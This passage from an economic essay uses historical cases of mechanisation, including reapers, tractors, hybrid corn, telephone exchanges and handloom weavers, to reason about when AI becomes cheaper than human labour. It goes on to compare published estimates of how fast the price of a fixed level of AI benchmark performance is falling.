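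That seriously weakens the claim that rising wages set the date of the invention. Allen's earlier series showed spinners' pay reaching 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, but he left that figure out of the 2018 version, and without it the series is flat from 1750 to 1779. The comparison between countries is better supported. At Allen's price for the jenny, an English wage of only about 3.8 pence for a full day would still have given a 15% return in the original calculation. But the French wage comes from Arthur Young, one of the travellers whose English figures Humphries and Schneider distrust, and nobody has yet collected comparable records of what French spinners were actually paid.

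### The mechanical reaper and the size of a farm

Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated horse-drawn reaping machines in the United States in 1833 and 1834. American farmers kept cutting grain by hand with cradles, a kind of scythe, for another twenty years before buying reapers in large numbers in the mid-1850s. Historians had usually attributed this to the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain and raised wheat prices. In the 1960s the economist Paul David argued instead, according to the Richmond Fed's summary, that most American farms had been too small for a reaper to be practical.

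David's argument takes three steps. A reaper costs its owner about the same each year in interest and wear whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred. What it saves grows with every acre, because each acre needs fewer days of hired labour. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the threshold farm size, the area of grain at which the reaper and the cradle cost the same:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage)

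Suppose, with invented figures, that a reaper costs $30 a year and saves 75 cents in wages on each acre of wheat, so it saves money overall only on farms with more than 40 acres of wheat. If wages rise by a third, the saving becomes a dollar an acre and the threshold falls to 30 acres. The wage rise alone would make the reaper worth buying for a farmer with 35 acres.

In the Midwest in the 1850s, demand for workers pushed up the price of labour relative to reapers. This lowered the threshold, the grain area above which a reaper was cheaper than hand labour. Meanwhile, grain production was moving west to flat, fertile land where farms were larger. David estimates that the threshold exceeded the average farm's grain area by about 21 acres in 1849–53, but by only about five acres in the following four years.

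The average farm was still below the threshold size when farmers were buying reapers by the thousand, so the average alone cannot explain adoption. It also depends on how many farms lie on each side of the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, repeated the threshold calculation for Ontario with the full distribution of farm sizes. The model's predictions follow the reaper's actual spread fairly closely. Canadian farmers took up the reaper about a decade after the Americans, and the value of Canada's annual output of farm implements rose from $413,000 to $2,685,000 between the censuses of 1861 and 1871.

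The distribution of farm sizes also explains why adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, even if farmers' thinking doesn't change. While the threshold is far above the size of most farms, lowering it by ten acres leads only a few large estates to adopt. Once it reaches the most common farm sizes, the same reduction leads many more farms to adopt. Esposito and Zhang's cutoff for AI tasks works the same way.

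Pomfret disagreed with David about what had moved the threshold. He argued that in Ontario, improvements to the machine mattered most, followed by the growing size of farms, with wages and reaper prices last. One such improvement was the self-rake reaper, which needed one operator instead of two. McCormick made his first self-rakers in 1861, and by 1864 they were two-thirds of his output. A farmer who turned down a reaper in 1840 and bought one later got a better machine, so the delay reflects the reaper's quality as well as its price.

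### Farmers who shared a reaper

David's threshold applies to a farmer who buys a reaper alone and uses it only on his own farm. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, found that many buyers shared a machine or cut their neighbours' fields for a fee. In a random sample from the McCormick company's sales ledgers, two or more people had bought the machine together in 24% of sales in 1854 and 23% in 1859. McCormick's advertisements claimed as early as 1849 that many farmers had earned back the price in one year by cutting for others, and a customer of a rival firm, Manny, described using his machine on about fifteen other farms in his town. Advertisements and testimonials exaggerate, but farmers' diaries from Minnesota and Iowa also mention shared and hired machines.

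If two farmers share a reaper equally, each needs only half the threshold acreage. A farmer who hires one by the acre has no threshold, because hiring saves money on a farm of any size if the fee per acre is lower than the wages it replaces. One recorded price from 1858 for hiring a mower, a related machine for cutting hay, is 62½ cents an acre.

Olmstead also questioned the cost side of David's calculation. In 1860, for example, a Manny reaper cost $135 in cash or $145 in three instalments over six months, which implies an interest rate of 29% a year. An Illinois agricultural committee assumed in the 1850s that a reaper would last only five years. Expensive credit and a short working life both raise the farm size at which buying a reaper alone paid off, so the early purchases by small farms are harder to explain unless farmers shared machines.

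Twenty years later Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, studied a large amount of new data on early buyers. Surprisingly many had small farms, and local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping had helped the reaper spread quickly. Pomfret had found no evidence that rentals and cooperation in Ontario invalidated his model, so sharing and renting may have varied from place to place. Some farms may also have been above the threshold because they had a reaper, since a farmer who no longer feared running short of workers at harvest could plant more wheat.

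A customer who buys AI by the token is like a farmer who hires a reaper by the acre. But the customer still has set-up costs, so AI is cheaper than human labour only above a certain volume of work, as with David's threshold.

### Tractors, horses and farm wages

The tractor took even longer to spread than the reaper. American farmers could buy one by 1910, but horses and mules still did much of the work in the 1930s, and the switch was not complete until about 1960. Economists often cite the delay as evidence that something other than cost held farmers back, such as ignorance, habit or a lack of credit.

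In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri tested whether costs alone could explain why farmers were slow to replace horses with tractors. They modelled a farm sector that chose whichever was cheaper, using actual wages and prices from 1910 to 1960 and estimates of how much tractors had improved. The model reproduced the slow start and later rush, even though its farmers made no mistakes and could always borrow. Early tractors were poor, so it made sense to wait for better ones, but wages had a larger influence. Working with horses took more labour, so it became the more expensive choice only when farm wages rose.

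According to *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of American tractors, a mature farm horse also needed about three acres of cropland for its feed. A farmer who bought a tractor could plant those acres with crops to sell. Saving on wages was only part of the tractor's financial benefit, so anyone who compared machine costs with wages alone would have dated the switch too late.

The model's success shows that costs are sufficient to explain the slow adoption of tractors, but not that every farmer had the credit and information the model assumes, because another explanation can fit the same curve. The model also takes wages as given, although the spread of tractors must have changed the demand for farm labour.

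Wages may matter much less to the timing of AI adoption. The cost of labour relative to capital differed between England and France by a factor of two and a half at most, and farm wages took decades to change enough to affect mechanisation. The price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen by more than a factor of two and a half in a single year. If the fall continues, the date at which an AI becomes cheaper than a person will depend mostly on the technology, and employers will often have good reason to wait for next year's model, just as farmers had good reason to wait for a better tractor.

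### Sudden losses of labour

Wages, machine prices and machine quality changed together in these cases, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of wages is easier to isolate when an event suddenly removes workers from some places but not others. If cheap labour delays mechanisation, farmers who lose it should mechanise sooner than similar farmers who keep it.

Before the Mississippi flood of 1927, cotton planters in the region relied on Black workers at very low wages. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compared flooded counties with similar counties nearby that stayed dry. Black residents left the flooded counties at once, and the population did not recover. Over the following years, landowners in those counties used more machinery and other capital than landowners in the dry ones.

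The planters tried to stop their workers from leaving, because farming with cheap labour suited them well. They mechanised when they lost the workers, although the machines had been on sale before. This is consistent with the threshold for employers on the low-wage side of it. But a flood also kills mules, wrecks equipment and changes the soil, and a planter who has to replace everything may buy modern machinery whatever labour costs. The comparison with dry counties cannot fully separate that effect from the loss of workers.

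The end of the bracero programme avoids this problem, since no property was lost. From 1942 the programme brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work. The American government ended it in 1964, partly to raise the wages of American farm workers, and excluded almost half a million braceros. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had depended heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. If the loss of workers had raised farm wages, wages should have grown faster in the states that lost the most workers.

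Clemens, Lewis and Postel studied the end of the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farm workers to the United States until 1964. They found no substantial effect on the wages or employment of American farm workers, and could rule out the wage increase that would have followed if farmers had kept their old methods. They concluded that farmers had changed methods. Tomato growers in California, for example, switched within a few years to a harvesting machine that already existed.

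Farmers mechanised even though wages hardly moved, which is consistent with the idea that high wages cause mechanisation. An employer has little reason to pay more for scarce workers when a machine would do the job for about the same money, so the cost of the machine limits how far wages rise. Researchers who looked for a visible rise in pay before each wave of mechanisation would miss cases like this one, and the same could happen with AI.

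The bracero evidence also covers some crops, such as asparagus, that had no workable harvesting machine in 1964. Their growers lost the same cheap labour as the tomato growers and responded by producing less. The histories of the jenny, the reaper and the tractor leave out such cases because historians chose those machines for their eventual success.

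## Why some substitutions came quickly after the threshold and others took decades

California's tomato growers switched to harvesting machines within a few years, while American farmers took half a century to replace their horses with tractors. The diffusion lag is the delay between a technology becoming cheaper for its users and most of them adopting it. It is hard to measure because the technology rarely becomes cheaper for all of them at once. Measuring from when the first user could profit includes years in which most people were right to wait, whereas measuring from when each user could profit counts only the delay that costs don't explain.

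### How a falling price produces an S-curve

Suppose many offices are considering the same AI service, and each adopts it as soon as the price per task falls to its break-even price. The break-even price is higher for offices that pay high wages or have a lot of work. The median break-even price is $20, and about two-thirds of offices fall between $10 and $40. The service starts at $160 per task, and its price halves every year.

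| Year | Price per task | Offices using the service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 | 0.1% |
| 1 | $80 | 2% |
| 2 | $40 | 16% |
| 3 | $20 | 50% |
| 4 | $10 | 84% |
| 5 | $5 | 98% |

The shares trace an S-shape, although every office follows the same rule. As with reapers and farm sizes, adoption is fastest while the price passes the most common break-even points. Economists call this a threshold or "probit" model of diffusion, after a statistical method that uses the same bell curve. If break-even prices follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the price falls at a constant rate, the share of users who have adopted by year t is

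Φ((ln m − ln P₀ + gt) / σ)

- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a position on the bell curve into a share of users.
- m is the median break-even price.
- P₀ is the starting price.
- g is the yearly rate at which the price falls, in logarithms.
- σ is the spread of the break-even prices, also in logarithms.

Going from 10% to 90% adoption then takes about 2.56 × σ/g years, which is two and a half years in the example. If the price took ten years to halve, the same offices would need about 26 years. If it fell fivefold every year, as the price of a given level of AI benchmark performance recently has, they would need 13 months. Real offices would take longer than that because they also pay for checking and set-up, which don't get cheaper that quickly.

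### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is seed from a cross between genetically different plants, and it gives a bigger harvest than ordinary seed. American farmers took it up at very different times and speeds. The economist Zvi Griliches described each area's history with a logistic curve, a standard formula for an S-shape, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957):

share of corn land planted with hybrids = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

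K is the ceiling that adoption finally reaches, b is the speed of adoption, and a sets the starting date. When b is 1, an area takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains regional differences in the adoption of hybrid corn largely by profit. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Much of the delay came from the supply of seed rather than from southern farmers. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed, so good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s.

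Once farmers could buy hybrid corn seed, they switched faster where it earned them more. Hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20% almost everywhere, but an extra 15% is 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50 and only three bushels on an acre that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more from switching. Profit also affected how much of the corn eventually became hybrid. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, compared with 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where harvests were poor and unreliable.

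Unlike the offices in the table, almost all of Iowa's farmers planted only part of their corn with hybrid seed the first time, because they doubted that it was any good. Griliches thought that large gains also sped up adoption because farmers could notice them sooner. An S-curve can result either from farmers learning from trials and neighbours or from differences in their break-even points, so the shape alone is weak evidence for either explanation. The differences between regions are better evidence that profit mattered.

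Griliches accepted that education, personality and social position, which sociologists had used to explain the order of adoption, might decide which farmer in a district went first, but he doubted that they explained the differences between districts. Social explanations are hard to separate from economic ones, because poor farmers usually had poor corn land. The western edge of the Corn Belt is a useful exception. Farmers there were not especially poor, but they adopted slowly because they gained little from the seed.

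### Electric motors in factories built for steam

A farmer could plant hybrid seed without changing much else about the farm, but a factory owner who bought an electric motor around 1900 usually had a building designed for steam. According to History News Network, one huge steam engine drove a whole production line, so factories stacked their machines on several floors around it and ran every drive belt at the same speed.

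Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories by 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). Devine (1983) puts steam's share at about 80% around that time. Electric motors had reached about 78% by 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used one.

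David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the productivity gains from electrification came late because factories had to be rearranged first. According to Buteau's summary in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats*, owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained almost nothing. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work.

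A new electric factory had to save enough in running costs to pay for the building as well as the motor. An owner with a sound old factory could therefore be right to keep the steam engine for years, even if a new electric factory would have been cheaper to run. We can't tell from Devine's figures for motor capacity how much of the delay this explains, because they also include motors that turned old shafts in old buildings. Factories also needed cheap electricity, and the supply took time to build.

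### Ninety years to automate the telephone exchange

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical replacement in 1889. AT&T, the company that ran most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company records and newspaper reports to find out why the change took so long.

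Most of the years between 1889 and 1919 passed before automatic equipment was good enough to be worth adopting, so those years are not part of the diffusion lag. AT&T tested the equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and gave no better service. The company's engineers did not expect savings in large cities until around 1917, when they thought machines could cut the number of operators needed there by 70 to 80%.

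AT&T also had to change almost everything around the switchboard. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, handled emergencies and helped lost callers. Customers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T added letters to the numbers on the dial. It printed new directories, replaced telephones, rewired exchanges and taught the public to dial.

Feigenbaum and Gross modelled this problem by assuming that firms save money when they use the same method for tasks that depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching calls and billing for them cost $80 when both are done manually. Automating either task saves $15, but using different methods for the two adds $20. Automating only one task therefore raises the total to $85, while automating both lowers it to $50.

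| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| People do both | $80 |
| Machine switches calls, people do the billing | $85 |
| Machines do both | $50 |

Automating only the switching raises the firm's costs, even though the machine does that task more cheaply than the operator. The firm gains only if it automates both tasks, which means buying two machines. It may therefore be sensible for the firm to do nothing for years and then automate both at once.

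AT&T took another sixty years to finish the change after it knew how to make it, mainly because the machines saved much less in small towns. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion, roughly ten thousand times as many as a town with 450. Feigenbaum and Gross assume the cost of manual switching grows with this number, which probably exaggerates the difference, because most pairs of subscribers never call each other. But AT&T's choices fit the general pattern. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones.

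Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AT&T, though a regulated monopoly, had an incentive to automate because regulators let it use new equipment to justify higher prices. This weakens the simpler explanation that AT&T was slow because it lacked competition. State-owned telephone services were just as slow. Britain's took from 1912 to 1976 to automate, and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991. AT&T also did not automate sooner in cities where more young women already had jobs, a rough sign of scarce labour. Costs don't explain every date. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939.

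### What happened to the operators

The switch to dial took several decades across the country but was sudden in each town, so the slow national pace gave little protection to operators whose own exchange was next. In most smaller cities, AT&T switched all its customers on the same day. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as operators then fell at once by 50 to 80%.

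One study followed individual telephone operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women nearby and with operators in cities that had not switched to automatic exchanges. Ten years later, women who had been operators in the cities that switched were about eight percentage points less likely to still be operators, roughly a third below the normal rate. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to have any job. Operators who still worked were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

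Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross found that their overall employment did not fall, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a shorter account, adds that working women aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 more often ended up in worse-paid ones. The lost jobs were only about 2% of employment for young, white, American-born women, so other employers had fairly few people to absorb. They might not have absorbed a much larger group.

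### Handloom weavers and falling pay

English handloom weavers worked at home and did well while the new spinning machines supplied them with cheap yarn. Then factories began to use power looms. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) collects the best available figures.

| | Earlier | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | 2,400 (1813) | 14,150 | at least 100,000 |
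| Handloom weavers | 184,000 (1806) | 240,000 | 200,000–250,000 |
| Weekly pay of handloom weavers | 240 pence (1806) | 99 pence | 75 pence (1830) |

The number of handloom weavers hardly fell for at least a decade after power looms began to spread, but their pay collapsed. They had few other jobs to move to, because factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820 and spinning was already largely mechanised. Some weavers also preferred independence at home to better pay under factory discipline.

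Power looms can't have caused all of this fall. By 1815 cotton workers' average pay had already dropped by a quarter from its 1806 level, yet there were only a few thousand power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so the influx of new weavers probably caused much of the early drop in pay. The power loom was hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the century, but by the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast.

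Low pay in turn slowed the adoption of machines. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, notes that hand-weavers of low-grade goods earned so little that employers saved hardly anything by using power looms instead. Hand-weavers also held on longer to fancy cloth that sold in small quantities or changed with fashion. Workers who can't leave an occupation may keep their jobs for years by accepting less money, so employment can stay level while they become much poorer.

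### Solar panels in Pakistan

Pakistan's recent switch to solar power was far quicker. According to Ember, an energy research group, the country imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, more than double the previous year. The power stations on its national grid had a total capacity of about 46 gigawatts. Comparing the two figures overstates solar's contribution, because panels produce nothing at night and average less than a fifth of their rated output, and some imported panels would still have been in warehouses at the end of the year. Even so, few countries have added generating capacity so quickly, and households, farms and factories bought most of it without a national plan.

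The panels had become very cheap just as grid electricity had become very expensive. A family could buy a few, put them on the roof and start saving within days. It didn't have to rewire the house or give up its grid connection, which it could still use after dark. A factory could do the same on a larger scale without moving any machines.

Pakistan's grid also became more expensive as it lost sales, whereas the handloom weavers cut their prices when they lost work. The grid had large fixed costs, including payments to power stations whether or not they ran. As customers bought less electricity, those who remained had to cover more of these costs, and their higher bills gave them more reason to buy solar panels.

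### Whether AI agents meet the conditions for speed

In the quick cases, users could buy a little at a time, change little else, keep the old method as a backup and save a large share of what they had been paying. AI agents have some of these advantages, but not for every kind of work.

The clearest advantage of AI agents is that firms can buy them in small amounts. An insurance office can pay for an agent by the token, use it through software it already has, and try it on fifty claims before trying it on fifty thousand, all without a new building. Iowa farmers similarly tried hybrid corn on a few acres first. This partly explains why workers have taken up AI quickly. Esposito and Zhang report that 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026, seven years after OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model. Computers took about 16 years after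 the first mass-market PCs to reach that share. Hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work, and counting from a later date would make AI adoption look faster still.

Firms have moved more slowly. In October 2026, 24% of American businesses with employees used AI in at least one part of their work, up from 17% in November 2025, when the Census Bureau first asked the question. These figures are weak evidence of substitution, because a firm counts as a user even if it has replaced no workers.

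The main reason to expect delays is the amount of reorganisation needed. A claims clerk looks up records, asks for missing documents, spots suspicious cases and answers for mistakes. Before an agent can take over, the office has to give it access to private records that may sit in several old systems, decide who is liable for a wrongly refused claim, and find a way to check far more decisions than a supervisor could read. If the agent decides in a minute but the claim then waits a week for a person's signature, the office gains little, as with a mechanical switchboard at AT&T when people still did all the work around it. Feigenbaum and Gross describe a similar problem at the US tax authority, which had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices when it began to process returns by computer in the 1960s.

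Firms could find it easier to reorganise around AI than around electricity or the telephone. An agent can often use the screens, documents and email that firms designed for people, whereas firms had to rearrange their factories to make full use of electric motors. An agent can also write some of the software that connects it to other systems. Firms would still face questions about who is liable and who may see a customer's medical file. Reorganisation should therefore be quickest in work such as programming, where the files are already digital and tests can catch many mistakes, and slowest where law or trust requires a named person.

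Firms that start from nothing can avoid much of the reorganisation, as the owner of a new single-storey factory could. An insurer founded in 2026 can design its claims process around agents from the first day. But new firms usually take a long time to displace old ones. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms founded in 1978 or later, at the start of the personal computer era, accounted for 42% of payroll employment by 1998. If AI spread mainly through new firms at that pace, replacing most human labour would take decades. It could go faster if new firms can grow without hiring. Payroll would then be a poor measure of how much work they had taken over.

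Keeping people as a backup is easy at first but may become harder. An office can let AI agents handle simple claims and send the rest to its clerks, as a Pakistani family uses the grid at night. But the clerks cost money even when idle, and those who rarely handle simple claims may lose the skill to check them. An office that dismisses its clerks saves more but can't easily return to using people.

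The price gap also shrinks when workers accept lower pay to keep their jobs, as the weavers did when their pay fell by almost 60% in 14 years. AI prices have recently fallen by more than that in a single year, so lower wages alone would not delay substitution for long. But an employer who expects to save little has less reason to take on the liability, the data problems and the new workflow.

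## How fast the price of a fixed level of AI ability is falling

How soon an AI becomes cheaper than a worker depends on how fast its price falls. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different prices.

### The price of an ability and the price of a model

The price at fixed ability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. To measure it, a researcher picks a test and a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score, and repeats the search at later dates with the same test and score. The cheapest model may be different each time.

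In a 2025 study, Epoch AI tracked the falling price of AI models that score 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. GPT-4 reached that score in March 2023.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 86% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| Early May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| Late May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |
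| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

The price fell about 208-fold in 23 months, or roughly 17-fold a year. Customers who always bought the best model saw nowhere near as large a fall. Anthropic's top model of March 2024 cost $30 per million tokens, twice what it then cost to get GPT-4's score, and its Claude Fable 5.1 of September 2026 still cost $10 for input and $50 for output. New models also tend to use more tokens on each task. But insurance claims don't get harder each year, so an office that only needs to process them can keep switching to cheaper models.

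### Epoch AI's estimate

The 2025 study found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. It compared prices per token, which can mislead because a reasoning model with cheap tokens may use thousands of them on one question.

In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each one, he calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over three years. The cost fell by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, it falls 13-fold in a year, to a little under 8% of the original.

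The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Roodman and Bye (2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents per question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for 0.04 cents.

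That example is far from typical, since it works out at about 80-fold a year. The dates suggest that it also includes OpenAI's 80% price cut to Luna on 30 July 2026, a fivefold reduction that came from one commercial decision about a model already on sale. At Luna's original price, the overall drop would have been about 145-fold, which is still enormous.

The price of a fixed level of ability fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year in games. Developers have trained models heavily on mathematics, where they can check answers automatically, and have less commercial reason to make models better at chess. If that explains the difference, the price of a skill that few developers care about may fall more slowly than average.

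The price of a given performance level also falls more slowly over time. When a model first reaches the level, the price drops by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it drops by 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competition and better technology bring the price down. The rate used in a forecast should therefore depend on how long AI has been able to do the task. Using the 13-fold average would underestimate the price drop for an ability that appeared last month and overestimate it for one that has been on sale for two years.

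Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of AI has fallen, on average, four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples appear to compare rates on a logarithmic scale, which would imply the following halving times.

| Technology | Time for the cost to halve |
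|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 13 months |
| Computing | 19 months |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 15 years |

The comparison with electricity is somewhat too favourable to AI. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1970 as in 1900, but two models with the same exam score may differ greatly at other work. The AI data also cover only three years in detail, with rougher evidence back to 2021, while the electricity figure is an average over a whole century.

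### Lower and higher estimates

Gundlach and colleagues reached their lower figure of five- to tenfold a year by a different method. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price listed at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. They then fitted an equation to the results:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price among models that perform equally well. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main estimates leave out any model that was worse and more expensive than an earlier one, because a customer choosing on price and score would never buy it.

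| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Yearly fall with all models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because Roodman's 13-fold estimate is within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for mathematics and only a little above their interval for science. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they exclude the price cuts of 2026 and the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fall faster for more recently reached levels of ability. Among models with the highest science scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with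 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

Of the three figures, the one for software is the closest to paid work but by far the least certain. It is based on 13 prices, and its interval includes a price increase.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a far slower fall, using 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu tracked each model's own price, as statistical agencies do with software, it fell only about 10% a year, because developers usually replace a model rather than reprice it. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices per token roughly halved each year. A revised version of the paper in November put the fall at about 1.7-fold a year.

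Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that a careful buyer would avoid. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker can pick the cheapest adequate model, so the studies of the cheapest models are a better guide to the cost threshold. But Zhu also found that some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, a problem that could affect any study of this kind. Excluding the suspect benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it changed the yearly rate of price decline by two-thirds of Zhu's original estimate. A benchmark that ranks models reliably can therefore still give the wrong rate.

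At the other extreme, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports a 56-fold fall in under six months, from $1.22 to 2.2 cents per task. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about a third of which is multi-step work by agents. We would expect a very fast fall from Roodman's results, because this level of ability was fairly new in February 2026 and the period includes the cut to Luna.

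The company wanted a model to read about ten thousand scientific papers and judge whether each had reused certain data. In August this cost a little over $100. At March prices, the same quality of reading would have cost several thousand dollars, and the company could have afforded to cover only a sample of the papers.

### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Any firm with chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress and divided out the improvement in chips. They attributed the rest to algorithms, meaning any technical improvement outside the hardware. Prices fell faster across all models than among open-weight models alone, and they attributed the difference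 to shrinking profit margins. Their estimates for two benchmarks are given below, and the factors multiply to give the total.

| Cause | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition and margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Technical progress is nearly identical in the two columns, so almost all of the difference between them comes from the gap between open-weight models and the rest. Labelling that gap "competition" slightly overstates the effect of competition, because the gap would also include any technical lead that closed developers had.

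The row for algorithms covers several improvements. Developers have made small models more capable by training them on better data and on the outputs of larger models. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 44% on MMLU, while by 2024 a Llama model with three billion scored 64%. The smaller model needs far less computation per token, because that computation grows with the number of weights. Many newer models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights.

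Other savings come from how providers run models for their customers. For example, a provider can cache the text an agent has already processed instead of processing it again at every step. Anthropic cut its charge for cached text by 75% in September 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, but left its input and output prices unchanged (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Woolf estimates that this reduced the cost of agentic coding by 70 to 75%. That assumes cached text makes up nearly the whole bill, so the saving would be smaller for an agent that writes a lot. A price index based only on input and output prices would have shown no change.

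Cheaper chips explain less of the fall in price than most people would guess. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a tenfold saving from hardware alone would take more than six years. Raw computing speed may understate the improvement, though, because inference also depends on memory and on links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Those figures include growth from buying more chips, so they don't show how much cheaper each chip became.

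Competition became more visible in 2026. OpenAI's chart showed that without the 80% cut, Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. In September, OpenAI released a new mid-range model at half its predecessor's discounted price. The same day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 for 20% less than Opus 5, or 60% less for cached text, and said the price was lower because the model needs less compute. Large customers may pay less than the listed prices. *Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) describes deep discounts that OpenAI used to win business from Anthropic.

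Competition can cut prices only until sellers' margins are gone. After that, further cuts have to come from lower costs, so the roughly 4.6-fold yearly fall in open-weight prices is a safer basis for a long forecast than the rates seen during a price war.

### Whether investors are paying for the price cuts

AI companies have lost a great deal of money, and Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that prices may have fallen partly because investors were subsidising customers. He expected a much slower decline once those losses were added back. If he is right, prices could rise again when investors want a return, and employers who had replaced staff with AI would have to pay more or rehire.

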